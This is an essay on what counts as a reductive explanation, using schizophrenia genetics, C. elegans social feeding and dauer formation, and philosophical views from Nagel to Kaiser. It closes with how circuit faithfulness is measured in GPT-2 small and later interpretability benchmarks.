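Research on the worm gives a sense of how dispersed the partial explanations are. When McGrath and colleagues crossed the N2 strain with a Hawaiian strain, two genes accounted for 79% of the variation among 78 lines in one response to oxygen and carbon dioxide. It helped that they started with only two strains and tested every line under the same conditions.

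Finding a locus also does not explain how it affects anyone. Researchers have identified 120 genes within the 287 loci as the most likely to matter, and *Mapping the cellular etiology of schizophrenia and complex brain phenotypes* moves from genes to cells, testing 461 types of human brain cell for association with the disorder. Such work may show which cells to study, but it does not establish what goes wrong in them.

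Other geneticists are reconsidering how to define the disorder. *Splitting schizophrenia* (2026) separates the genetic influences that schizophrenia shares with bipolar disorder from those that it does not. The shared part makes up 46.1% of the genetic variance in schizophrenia and the specific part 53.9%, and the two parts relate differently to cognition and education. This suggests that a single explanation of schizophrenia may be the wrong thing to look for, though it does not show that schizophrenia is two diseases, because the division depends on using bipolar disorder for the comparison.

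### Explaining one locus

The best-known attempt to explain a locus concerns the gene C4, which encodes a protein in the complement system, a group of immune proteins that mark microbes for destruction. In the developing brain, complement proteins also mark unneeded synapses, which immune cells called microglia then remove. This pruning is a normal part of development.

C4 comes in two types, C4A and C4B, and people differ in how many copies they have of each. Extra copies of C4A go with a higher risk of schizophrenia, while extra copies of C4B do not, according to *Divergence of C4A and C4B in first-episode psychosis* (2026). The proposed explanation is:

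more copies of C4A → more C4A protein in the brain → more marked synapses → too much pruning → schizophrenia

Most of these steps have some evidence behind them. Aswin Sekar and colleagues found higher C4A expression in postmortem brain tissue from people with schizophrenia, according to *Is it possible to prevent excessive synaptic pruning in schizophrenia* (2025). *Divergence of C4A and C4B in first-episode psychosis* adds that disabling key complement genes reduces how much synaptic material microglia take up. Patients also have fewer synapses than other people, and microglia take up too much synaptic material in experiments with patient-derived cells. The last step has the weakest support, since nobody has shown how losing synapses leads someone to hear voices or hold delusions.

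The effect on any one person is small. In Sekar and colleagues' 2016 study, the odds of schizophrenia differed by a factor of about 1.3 between the lowest-risk and highest-risk common forms of the C4 region. For a disorder that affects about one person in a hundred, that would raise the risk from 1% to about 1.3%. The association also comes from studies of people of European ancestry, as *Peripheral complement C4 protein in schizophrenia* (2026) points out, so it may not be as strong in other populations.

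Biologists have also found other ways C4 might act. *The role of the microbiota-gut-brain axis in schizophrenia* (2025) describes evidence that too much C4 disrupts the transport of a transmitter receptor inside cells, which also leads to a loss of synapses. *Peripheral complement C4 protein in schizophrenia* reports that patients with more copies of C4A have more C4 protein in their neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and suggests that these cells may enter the brain at critical periods. Either route could operate alongside pruning by microglia or matter more than it does.

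There is one sign that an explanation of one locus may help to explain another. *Complement receptor C3ar1 deficiency does not alter brain structure or functional connectivity* (2025) describes a second risk locus, at a gene called CSMD1, whose protein probably inhibits complement. Animal and laboratory studies link the risk variants at both loci to more complement activity in the brain and to fewer synapses. But the paper's own experiment found no effect on brain structure or connectivity from the loss of one complement receptor, C3ar1. That result counts against a role for this receptor, though not against the whole explanation.

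This leaves most of the 287 loci without a comparable explanation. *Schizophrenia*, a review from September 2026, still calls complement and microglia "candidate mechanisms", and *A review of post-GWAS studies in schizophrenia* (2025) describes the exact causes of risk as "unclear and highly heterogeneous". The association studies do support one broad generalisation, that many common variants each have a small effect on risk. Many other human traits show similar patterns, so the generalisation applies much more widely than anything biologists know about RMG. But it is a statistical pattern and does not explain how any of the variants works.

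Some researchers now use social feeding in worms to study NRXN1, a human gene for a protein at synapses. People who are missing part of this gene have a higher risk of schizophrenia. In *Functional comparison of control and 3' deletion human NRXN1 isoforms* (2025), about 40 of every 50 worms without NPR-1 clumped, and significantly fewer did so if they also lacked the worm's own version of NRXN1. The researchers then tested four normal human versions of the protein in these worms, and three made no apparent difference to clumping. The experiment uses clumping as a convenient measure of whether a human protein can work in a worm. It does not connect the explanation of social feeding to an explanation of schizophrenia.

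## Is a partial explanation still a reduction?

Schaffner called the 2002 explanation of social feeding a partial reduction because it connects what a group of worms does to their neurons and proteins. Other philosophers accept much the same biology but describe such explanations differently. Some think they are reductions without qualification, while others think "reduction" is the wrong word, or that philosophers gave up too early on deriving one theory from another.

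### Intervening on molecules and tracking behaviour

The philosopher John Bickle thinks neuroscientists already reduce mind to molecules. In *Reducing mind to molecular pathways* (2006), he says they do this by altering a molecular pathway in an animal's neurons and then measuring the animal's behaviour with tests that experimental psychologists already accept as tests of memory, attention or perception. His main case is social recognition memory, a mammal's memory of another animal it has met. Bickle calls his view ruthless reductionism, and it bypasses everything between the molecules and the behaviour.

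The research on social feeding fits this description well. Course slides from UC San Diego quote Bickle as allowing interventions in "cellular activity or molecular pathways within specific neurons", which covers both the mutants and the laser. By his standard, de Bono and his coworkers had a reduction in 2002, although they did not know what the worms were avoiding.

Bickle also holds that once neuroscientists have a complete cellular and molecular explanation, psychological explanations "become otiose" (quoted in Endicott) and are useful only for suggesting where to look. But his own method depends on psychology, because without an accepted test of memory, nobody could tell that the altered animal had lost a memory rather than its sense of smell. Bickle can answer that neuroscientists need psychologists to identify what to explain, but that this does not make psychologists' explanations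 any better.

Jacqueline Sullivan raised a more damaging objection in 2009. It concerns Bickle's best-known example, a long-lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists associate with memory. Experiments link it to CREB, a protein that controls whether certain genes are active, and Bickle infers that the same pathway is responsible in all mammals, inside and outside the laboratory. Sullivan replies that researchers can detect such a specific molecular effect only by removing most of the variation found in ordinary animals. Removing more of it makes the experiment more reliable but its results less applicable to those animals. Neuroscientists have found several molecular routes to this kind of strengthening.

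The worms show that the danger is real, since the standard laboratory strain feeds alone and almost no wild strain does.

### The dormant larva

Michal Arciszewski defends molecular reduction against this objection in *Reducing the Dauer Larva* (2013). A young *C. elegans* in bad conditions can stop developing and become a dauer larva, a dormant form that can survive for months, whereas a worm normally lives two or three weeks. In 1977 Donald Riddle began a series of experiments to find out what triggers the change.

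Researchers have found four changes to standard laboratory conditions that make worms go dormant: too little food, no cholesterol in the jelly, a temperature of about 27°C instead of 15–25°C, and extra pheromone, which normally signals crowding. With enough pheromone, every worm goes dormant even when food is plentiful. A worm that has begun to go dormant can still return to normal development if someone moves it to better conditions before its second moult.

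Biologists later worked out the molecular steps. Food, pheromone and temperature affect signals in the worm's sensory neurons, and these signals control how much of a protein called DAF-9 two hormone-producing cells contain. DAF-9 completes the conversion of cholesterol into a hormone, which binds to a receptor called DAF-12. In outline:

food, pheromone, temperature → sensory neurons → DAF-9 → hormone → DAF-12 → normal growth

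When the hormone is missing at the critical times, DAF-12 switches the worm to dormancy. The worm needs cholesterol to make the hormone, which also explains why removing cholesterol has an effect of its own.

Arciszewski argues that this is a reduction because both sciences explain the same thing. The conditions that Riddle's group had varied became the control conditions for the molecular experiments, so both sets of researchers were explaining the proportion of worms that go dormant in a specified dish. Arciszewski avoids Sullivan's objection by making no claim about every dormant worm in the wild. He also rejects Schaffner's description of such results as fragmentary, because the molecular model puts four separate triggers into one network.

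Schaffner is right about the triggers, since ecologists might explain the responses to hunger and heat separately, and the model shows where they meet. It is less clear that he has found the identities that a Nagelian reduction requires, because a shortage of hormone causes a worm to go dormant, and a cause is not identical with its effect.

Alan Love and Andreas Hüttemann draw a related distinction. In *Comparing Part-Whole Reductive Explanations in Biology and Physics*, they point out that physicists often explain a whole by what its parts are doing at the same moment. If the molecules of a gas do not interact, its energy is simply the sum of theirs:

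E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Biologists more often explain what a whole does by what its parts did earlier. A heart beats because its cells have contracted, and they contract because proteins inside them have moved. Such explanations combine claims about what the heart is made of with claims about what causes it to beat.

The dauer model is mostly causal. The two sciences share a set of observations, and Arciszewski traces his view to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1956 required only that a new theory account for the old theory's observations at least as systematically as the old theory did. The dauer model meets that standard and also Schaffner's, since he allowed the connecting statements in a partial reduction to be causal. But it does not show that molecular models supply identities between the terms of two theories.

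### Mechanisms at several levels

Arciszewski maintains that his explanation is purely molecular. It mentions cells, but he treats them only as the place where the chemistry happens. He argues that killing the two hormone-producing cells matters because the worm loses its hormone, just as farmers castrate animals to remove their hormones.

Mechanists, including Machamer, Darden and Craver, see no reason to prefer the molecular description. They hold that we explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that produce it, at whatever levels those occur. As Faucher summarises their view, a mechanism's parts may contain mechanisms, and researchers stop looking for lower-level ones when more detail is unnecessary, unavailable or inappropriate. Where they stop depends on their question and field. On this view, an explanation of social feeding integrates facts about proteins, neurons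 and worms, and calling it a reduction wrongly suggests that the facts about proteins are enough to explain the behaviour.

Arciszewski's argument works for the hormone because a single substance seems to account for what the cells contribute. Social feeding is harder to treat this way, because a neuron such as ASK may affect the worm just by being alive and connected to RMG. A chemist could in principle describe this in molecular terms, but she would still have to include which cells connect to which.

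Some mechanists make a similar argument about classical genetics. In *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, Tudor Baetu asks whether molecular details can correct a classical explanation without reducing it. Geneticists test whether two recessive mutations are in the same gene by crossing the two mutants. If the offspring are normal, each parent must have supplied a working copy of the gene that was defective in the other, so the mutations are in different genes.

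Baetu imagines a case where this test misleads. An organism needs three enzymes to process some substance. The gene for one of them never varies in the population, so breeders cannot detect it. The other two enzymes work only as a joined pair, so crossing a mutant for one with a mutant for the other produces abnormal offspring even though the mutations are in different genes. A breeder would conclude that a single gene is involved, while a biochemist would count three. The biochemist's explanation of the inheritance pattern is better, but it still refers to alleles that separate and recombine, as Morgan's did.

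Baetu's example is good evidence that molecular biology can improve classical explanations without eliminating them. It is weaker evidence against reduction, because Schaffner's model also begins by correcting the older theory. To show that a reduction has failed, Baetu would also need to show that the corrected explanation cannot be derived, and his example does not address this.

Mechanists and reductionists are closer than one would expect from their labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers can use the idea of a mechanism to say what an explanatory reduction is. Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, writes that mechanists and ruthless reductionists both claim to account for the same experiments on CREB and memory.

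### Going up before going down

The disagreement so far has been about how far down an explanation must go, but Faucher adds that some explanations must first include a level above the individual. He discusses neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's hypothesis that some children need more play than modern society allows, and that the lack of it contributes to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, perhaps because the frontal lobes develop slowly. A researcher following this idea would study schools and playgrounds before turning to the brain and its molecules. Faucher calls this approach "augmentationist" because it adds a level above the child.

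Panksepp's idea was only a hypothesis, so it illustrates what such an explanation would look like without showing that one succeeds. Faucher's example of face recognition has more evidence behind it. Six-month-old babies can tell both people and monkeys apart by their faces, but older children can do this only with people. Over the same period, the brain activity involved becomes concentrated in a smaller area. To explain how this area comes to specialise in human faces, we have to mention the faces around the child.

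Sometimes an explanation may not need to go down another level. Faucher observes that old couples remember more of their life together when someone questions them jointly, because they prompt each other. Molecules are involved whenever either of them remembers anything, but the prompting is what distinguishes the joint interview from the separate ones.

None of this refutes reduction in principle, as Faucher and Schaffner agree. Scientists could still try to discover how play affects the molecules of the frontal lobe, but Faucher argues that this would make the effect of play more intelligible without making play irrelevant. The social feeding example supports him, because biologists understood what the neurons were doing much better once they had looked outside the worm and found that bacteria use up oxygen.

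### Approximate derivations

Nagel's defenders think philosophers abandoned his model too readily. Foad Dizadji-Bahmani, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2010 that the usual objections either disappear on closer inspection or raise substantive questions without refuting the model. Sarkar, who would relax strict deduction to allow approximation, agrees in part. In *Nagel on reduction*, he uses the physics of heat and classical genetics to argue that Nagel was right to treat reduction as a kind of explanation.

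Sarkar also defends Nagel's flexibility about bridge principles, which could be one-way or two-way, and could be definitions, conventions or discoveries. He thinks the fact that many different molecular arrangements can produce the same trait is no objection to reduction. One-way links are enough for single cases, but they are not in general enough to derive the laws of the older science.

Other philosophers tried to allow for such cases by redefining what a theory is. Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, describes the structuralist approach, which he once favoured. Structuralists treat a theory as a collection of mathematical models and a reduction as a way of pairing the models of two theories. Several models of the basic theory can be paired with the same model of the older one, so reduction is still possible when different molecular arrangements produce the same trait.

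In 1967, Schaffner had found a problem with an early version of this idea. The theory of heat and the theory of moving fluids can have the same mathematical form, but nobody thinks either reduces to the other. The structuralist C. U. Moulines therefore also required links between the things the two theories describe, such as the link between a gene and a sequence of molecules. This solves the problem, but the new links serve much the same purpose as Nagel's bridge principles. Bickle eventually decided that no relation between theories, however flexible, describes what molecular neuroscientists do.

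Allowing approximation helps most when there are definite laws to approximate. Optics has Fresnel's formulas, and a physicist can calculate how close Maxwell's theory comes to them. Nobody has comparable laws for how worms feed. We can deduce from the 2002 model that an *npr-1* mutant without ASH and ADL will feed alone, but this is a prediction about one kind of worm, and no older theory of feeding follows from it. Nagel's defenders may well be right about physics, but that doesn't show that their model fits explanations like this one.

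### Reduced case by case

Endicott proposes a compromise between reducing a theory and replacing it. On Schaffner's scale, the similarity between the old theory and its corrected version decides between the two. Endicott thinks this gives the wrong result for a theory whose terms match the molecular ones many-to-many. Such a theory is very unlike anything we could derive from chemistry, so Schaffner would have to replace it, however useful it is.

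Endicott therefore adds a middle region, which he calls reception. In this region, scientists keep the older theory and its terms and settle for token reduction, the case-by-case identities that Kimbrough proposed for genetics. In the worm example, biologists would keep the term "social feeding" and identify a particular clump at a particular time with the particular worms pressed together at the edge of the lawn.

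Schaffner knew of token reduction and thought its supporters had overstated it. He pointed out in 1993 that geneticists identify a gene with a piece of DNA for all the bacteria that have the gene, not just for one bacterium. Endicott replies that geneticists also have to apply their theory to individual organisms, and that an account of reduction should cover such cases when nothing more general is available.

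Finding these identities can be hard. Endicott's examples include a country's labour force, which does not correspond to any natural unit in neuroscience or physics, and a belief, which may be spread across parts of a network that also store other beliefs. He suggests that neighbouring sciences may have to adjust to each other before their units match.

His proposal gives a good reason to keep higher-level terms, but it does not capture what biologists learned in 2002. They wanted to know what makes worms gather, and identifying one clump with particular worms does not answer that question. The important result was the generalization that *npr-1* mutants stop gathering when they lose both ASH and ADL. Schaffner's objection therefore has some force here, even though his scale does not allow for theories that scientists can neither reduce nor replace.

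### Three marks of a reductive explanation

In *The Limits of Reductionism in the Life Sciences*, Kaiser (2011) starts from how biologists use the word "reductionism" and finds three marks of a reductive explanation.

She requires the explanation to refer only to things at a lower level than what it explains, but these need not be molecules. For example, an ecologist can reductively explain a change in a population by the size and growth of individual organisms.

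Many reductive explanations also focus on what is inside the system and ignore or simplify its surroundings. For example, biologists explain how a muscle fibre contracts by describing the proteins inside it, and mention the nerve only as an "incoming neuronal signal". Kaiser did not require this feature in 2011, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she did in her later work.

Her remaining mark is that the explanation describes the parts in isolation. The parts may interact with one another, but the explanation includes only what biologists can learn by studying them outside the system, for example in a dish rather than in the living animal.

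The 2002 worm model has the lower-level mark because it explains the behaviour of a group in terms of neurons, channels and receptors. The unpleasant substance from the bacteria is outside the worms, but it is a molecule, and Kaiser likewise treats signalling molecules outside a cell as external to the cell but at a lower level. The bacteria matter in the model only as the source of the substance, so the fact that they are a whole population need not count against it, even though Kaiser excludes other populations from reductive explanations in ecology.

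The model counts as internal under Kaiser's 2011 version of the criterion, which allows simplified inputs, but not if every factor must be a physical part of the system. The stimulus comes from outside, and the model treats it as an unspecified signal that starts the process, much as the muscle explanation treats the nerve. The later research makes the surroundings harder to simplify, because worms in a clump lower the oxygen around them and so change the signal they are responding to.

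The model clearly lacks the isolation mark. De Bono and his coworkers disabled genes and killed neurons in living worms and watched how the worms fed. A researcher who studied ASH neurons in a dish could find that they respond to noxious chemicals, but not that they promote social feeding or that ADL neurons can promote it when ASH is gone.

So the model has one of Kaiser's three marks of reductive explanation, has a second on a lenient reading, and lacks the third. By her account it is not fully reductive. Bickle's account treats it as a reduction because of the same experiments that count against it on Kaiser's, since he wants researchers to intervene in a living animal and observe how the animal behaves.

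There is some reason to doubt the isolation mark. If it is about how biologists obtained their evidence, two laboratories could give the same explanation and only one would have a reduction. It makes more sense as a claim that a system's parts behave in much the same way inside it and outside it. Whether this is true of an animal is useful to know, and for social feeding it seems to be false, since a neuron's contribution depends on which other neurons are present and connected to it.

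### Facts and words

Here is how each view would classify the 2002 model:

| View | What counts as a reduction | Is the worm model one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's defenders | Deriving a theory, at least approximately, from a more basic one | No |
| Bickle | Changing behaviour by intervening on cells or molecules | Yes |
| Mechanists | They prefer to speak of integrating levels | They would not call it one |
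| Schaffner | Explaining a whole by its parts, with connecting statements | Partly |
| Endicott | Identifying kinds or, failing that, particular cases | Case by case |
| Kaiser | The marks above | Not fully |

These verdicts differ even though everyone in the table can accept all the results about ASH and ADL, so much of the disagreement is about the word "reduction". If Nagel's defenders said "derivation" and Bickle said "intervention" instead, they could agree about this model. Whether to say that biologists reduced social feeding or that they integrated several levels is also mostly a question of wording.

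Other disagreements are factual. Sullivan and Bickle differ over whether a molecular pathway found in one kind of experiment works the same way elsewhere, which neuroscientists can test by repeating the experiment in other conditions and other animals. Researchers can also find out whether more play would help children with attention problems. Kaiser describes a dispute in cancer research that is about what causes tumours, though it looks like one about reductionism. One side attributes tumours to mutations in a cell's genes and the other to a breakdown in how the tissue is organised, and which side is right does not depend on what anyone means by "reduction".

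Bickle's claim that a complete molecular explanation would make psychology redundant could affect which research people fund and which explanations they teach, so the dispute over it is not just about a word. But an experiment may not be able to settle it. Two people could agree about every molecule in an animal's brain and still disagree about whether "it remembers the other animal" explains anything further.

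## How much of a neural network's behaviour does a circuit account for?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also try to explain a whole by some of its parts. They examine a trained neural network's internal calculations to work out what procedure it follows. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that most of the research covers only fragments of this goal. One such fragment is the study of circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections, each said to carry out one behaviour.

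Someone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and switch any component off and on again, so she can measure how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces. One well-known figure is 87%, for a circuit in a small language model. Later work has shown how much such figures depend on the method of measurement.

### The parts of a language model

The small language model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a piece of text and gives a score, or logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as likely, so a difference of 2 makes it about seven times as likely.

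For each token in the text, GPT-2 small keeps a long list of numbers, which passes through 12 layers. Two kinds of component add to these numbers. An attention head gives a weight to each token up to the current position and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to that position. Each layer has 12 heads, for a total of 144. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

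All the components add to the same running list, so each one can use the output of any earlier one. Researchers draw this as a diagram with the components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. A circuit is a part of this diagram.

### How researchers find a circuit

A researcher first chooses a task, meaning a set of prompts that call for the same kind of answer. In indirect object identification, the prompts resemble "When Mary and John left the house, John gave the keys to", and the right continuation is "Mary". She then chooses a measure, which for this task is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

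Next she ablates components, by switching them off or replacing their output with something neutral, and sees how far the measure falls. She keeps the components that matter. Finally she ablates all the others at once to check that the circuit can do the task without them.

Ablating a component by setting its output to zero can disrupt much more than the task, because later components may depend on its usual level of activity. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the component's average output over many similar prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Both methods remove information that varies between the prompts, such as which name occurs twice, but keep information that stays constant, such as the fact that a name should come next.

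### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness is a score for how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything else is ablated. If m is the chosen measure, averaged over the prompts, a common version is

F = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A circuit scores 0 if it matches the performance of the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches that of the full model. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

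Suppose the margin in favour of "Mary" is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.3 for the circuit. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, and the researcher might report that the circuit accounts for 80% of the behaviour.

Now suppose there were only four prompts, and that on each of them the full model scored 4.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5:

| Prompt | Circuit's lead for "Mary" | F |
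|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The circuit and the full model have the same average, but on the fourth prompt the circuit wrongly scores "John" above "Mary". On the first two prompts it scores "Mary" above "John" by a wider margin than the full model does, which offsets the error, so a researcher who reports only the average would miss it.

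### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. To their knowledge, their work was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. To test one route at a time, they ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced what a head sent along that route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the lead for "Mary" shrank, the route mattered.

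The main heads carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads register that "John" has occurred before, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next heads give less weight to "John".
3. Name mover heads copy the name that still has the most weight, which is "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. For the third step, they calculated what a name mover head would write if it gave all its weight to a single name. That name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

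The whole circuit has 26 of the 144 heads. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence, and if we count every head at every position separately, the circuit is just 1.1% of the total. The full model favoured the right name by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, the lead changed by 0.46, or 13%. This is the source of the 87%. (They did not subtract a score for the fully ablated model, but it should be close to zero if the ablation removes all information about the names.)

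Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they tested the circuit, so the 26 heads did not produce this result alone. In a separate experiment, they found that the model could usually still do the task when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but could not do it at all when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. So the circuit depends on a large part of the network that its description does not explain.

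The 87% figure also covers only how well the circuit preserves the lead of the right name over the wrong one. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of just 49%, since many other words could come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at about 80%. A complete account of the answer would also have to explain why the model produces a name at all.

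Wang and colleagues found another problem when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. The lead fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Heads that normally contribute little or do something else had started copying the name instead. The researchers picked out eight of these and called them backup name movers. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

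Backups make a high faithfulness score less informative. If a model has two separate routes to the right answer, and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them would get a perfect score while leaving out half of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. If a researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the two should still behave alike. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found some for which the difference was as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original lead. So the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

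The task does not require so many parts. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, and one with a single layer and two heads got every answer right. GPT-2 small learned from general text and also uses its heads for many other things, which may be why its circuit is so much larger.

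### Scores that change with the ablation

The formula for faithfulness does not specify how to ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven published studies and finds that no two used the same method. It then retests the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a head as a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues specified edges between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

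Other choices lowered the score, even though the circuit and the model stayed the same. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's lead is 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/7, or 71%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the same circuit with the second.

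They also found that the circuit behaved like the invented example above, matching the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model hardly preferred either name on those prompts, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The circuit also did better when the sentence began with "John and Mary" than with "Mary and John".

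Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation method, because the method helps to define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny model that researchers had built directly from a known program. For each character in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection supplies an attention head with the position of each character. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems unnecessary. If zero ablation is used instead, the information is destroyed and the connection seems essential.

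Either result can be right, depending on whether working out positions is part of what we want to explain. Likewise, a researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 produces a name at all should use zero ablation, and one who takes that for granted should use mean ablation. This is a good reason to report the method with every score. But the choice of method doesn't account for the variation between prompts, which was large even when Miller and colleagues kept the method fixed.

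### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests of what an ideal circuit should be like:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should reveal nothing about how well the full model does.
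- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers have added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from models built from known programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuits in advance. The other four were for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), naming the next variable in Python documentation, identifying indirect objects, and completing a year so that an event does not end before it begins.

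| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the two that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, and the other two came from much smaller networks.

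These results sound worse than they are. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not how much worse it does, so a circuit that was very slightly worse on every prompt would fail. Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A random circuit of that size probably still lacks something the task needs, but the comparison does rule out luck as the explanation for Wang and colleagues' result.

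The failure on minimality is easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. So both published circuits include some connections that contribute almost nothing. The completeness test suggests that the indirect-object circuit also omits parts that the model can use.

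They also found that knocking out either of the GPT-2 circuits with a form of resample ablation did more damage than knocking out the entire model. A large drop after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains everything important.

### A shared benchmark

By 2025 researchers had many automatic methods for finding circuits, and usually judged each by its own measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed prompts, models and ablations. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions from a test called ARC. Its largest model is Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters.

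A method has to supply a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. Mueller and colleagues plot the faithfulness of each circuit against its size and calculate the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of connections in the circuit, and CMD stands for circuit-model distance. The best CMD is zero. A separate score, the area under the curve itself, is higher for circuits that do the task better, whether or not they resemble the model.

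Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported new entries from three teams that November. The distances below are for random circuits, the best method in the original benchmark and the best new entry:

| Task and model | Random | Original best | New best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
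| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easier science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

Most of these distances are very small, so the methods do far better than chance. But a low distance does not guarantee that a method's small circuits are faithful, because the formula gives equal weight to every step from 0% to 100% of the connections. A method could score 0.02 even if all its circuits with under 2% of the connections reproduced none of the network's behaviour, so long as the larger ones were perfect. This matters because researchers usually hope for small circuits, which people can understand.

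The score for doing the task well can also mislead, because a method can raise it by keeping the components that help and dropping those that work against the right answer. The best new entry scored 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which means that its circuits, on average across sizes, favoured the right name by far more than the full model did. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that work against the right name, which they called negative name movers. Leaving them out makes a circuit better at the task but less accurate as a description of GPT-2.

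Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a particular circuit for identifying indirect objects, so that they could check the methods against a known answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the expected score for guessing, the best method scored 0.81 at picking out the right connections. The method that measures the effect of ablating each connection exactly, rather than estimating it, scored 0.28. It was slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the effect of removing several at once.

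The benchmark covers only combinations of task and model where the model is right at least 75% of the time, so it doesn't measure how well these methods explain a model's mistakes. Another problem is that the indirect-object circuit is well known, so an AI system that "finds" it may be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit in detail, although it credits the discovery to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Redwood Research.

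### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that each do many unrelated things. Single neurons are often no easier to interpret, because one may respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore used smaller units called features. They studied an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

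Researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. The transcoder has millions of features, but only a few are active at once. The largest version for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

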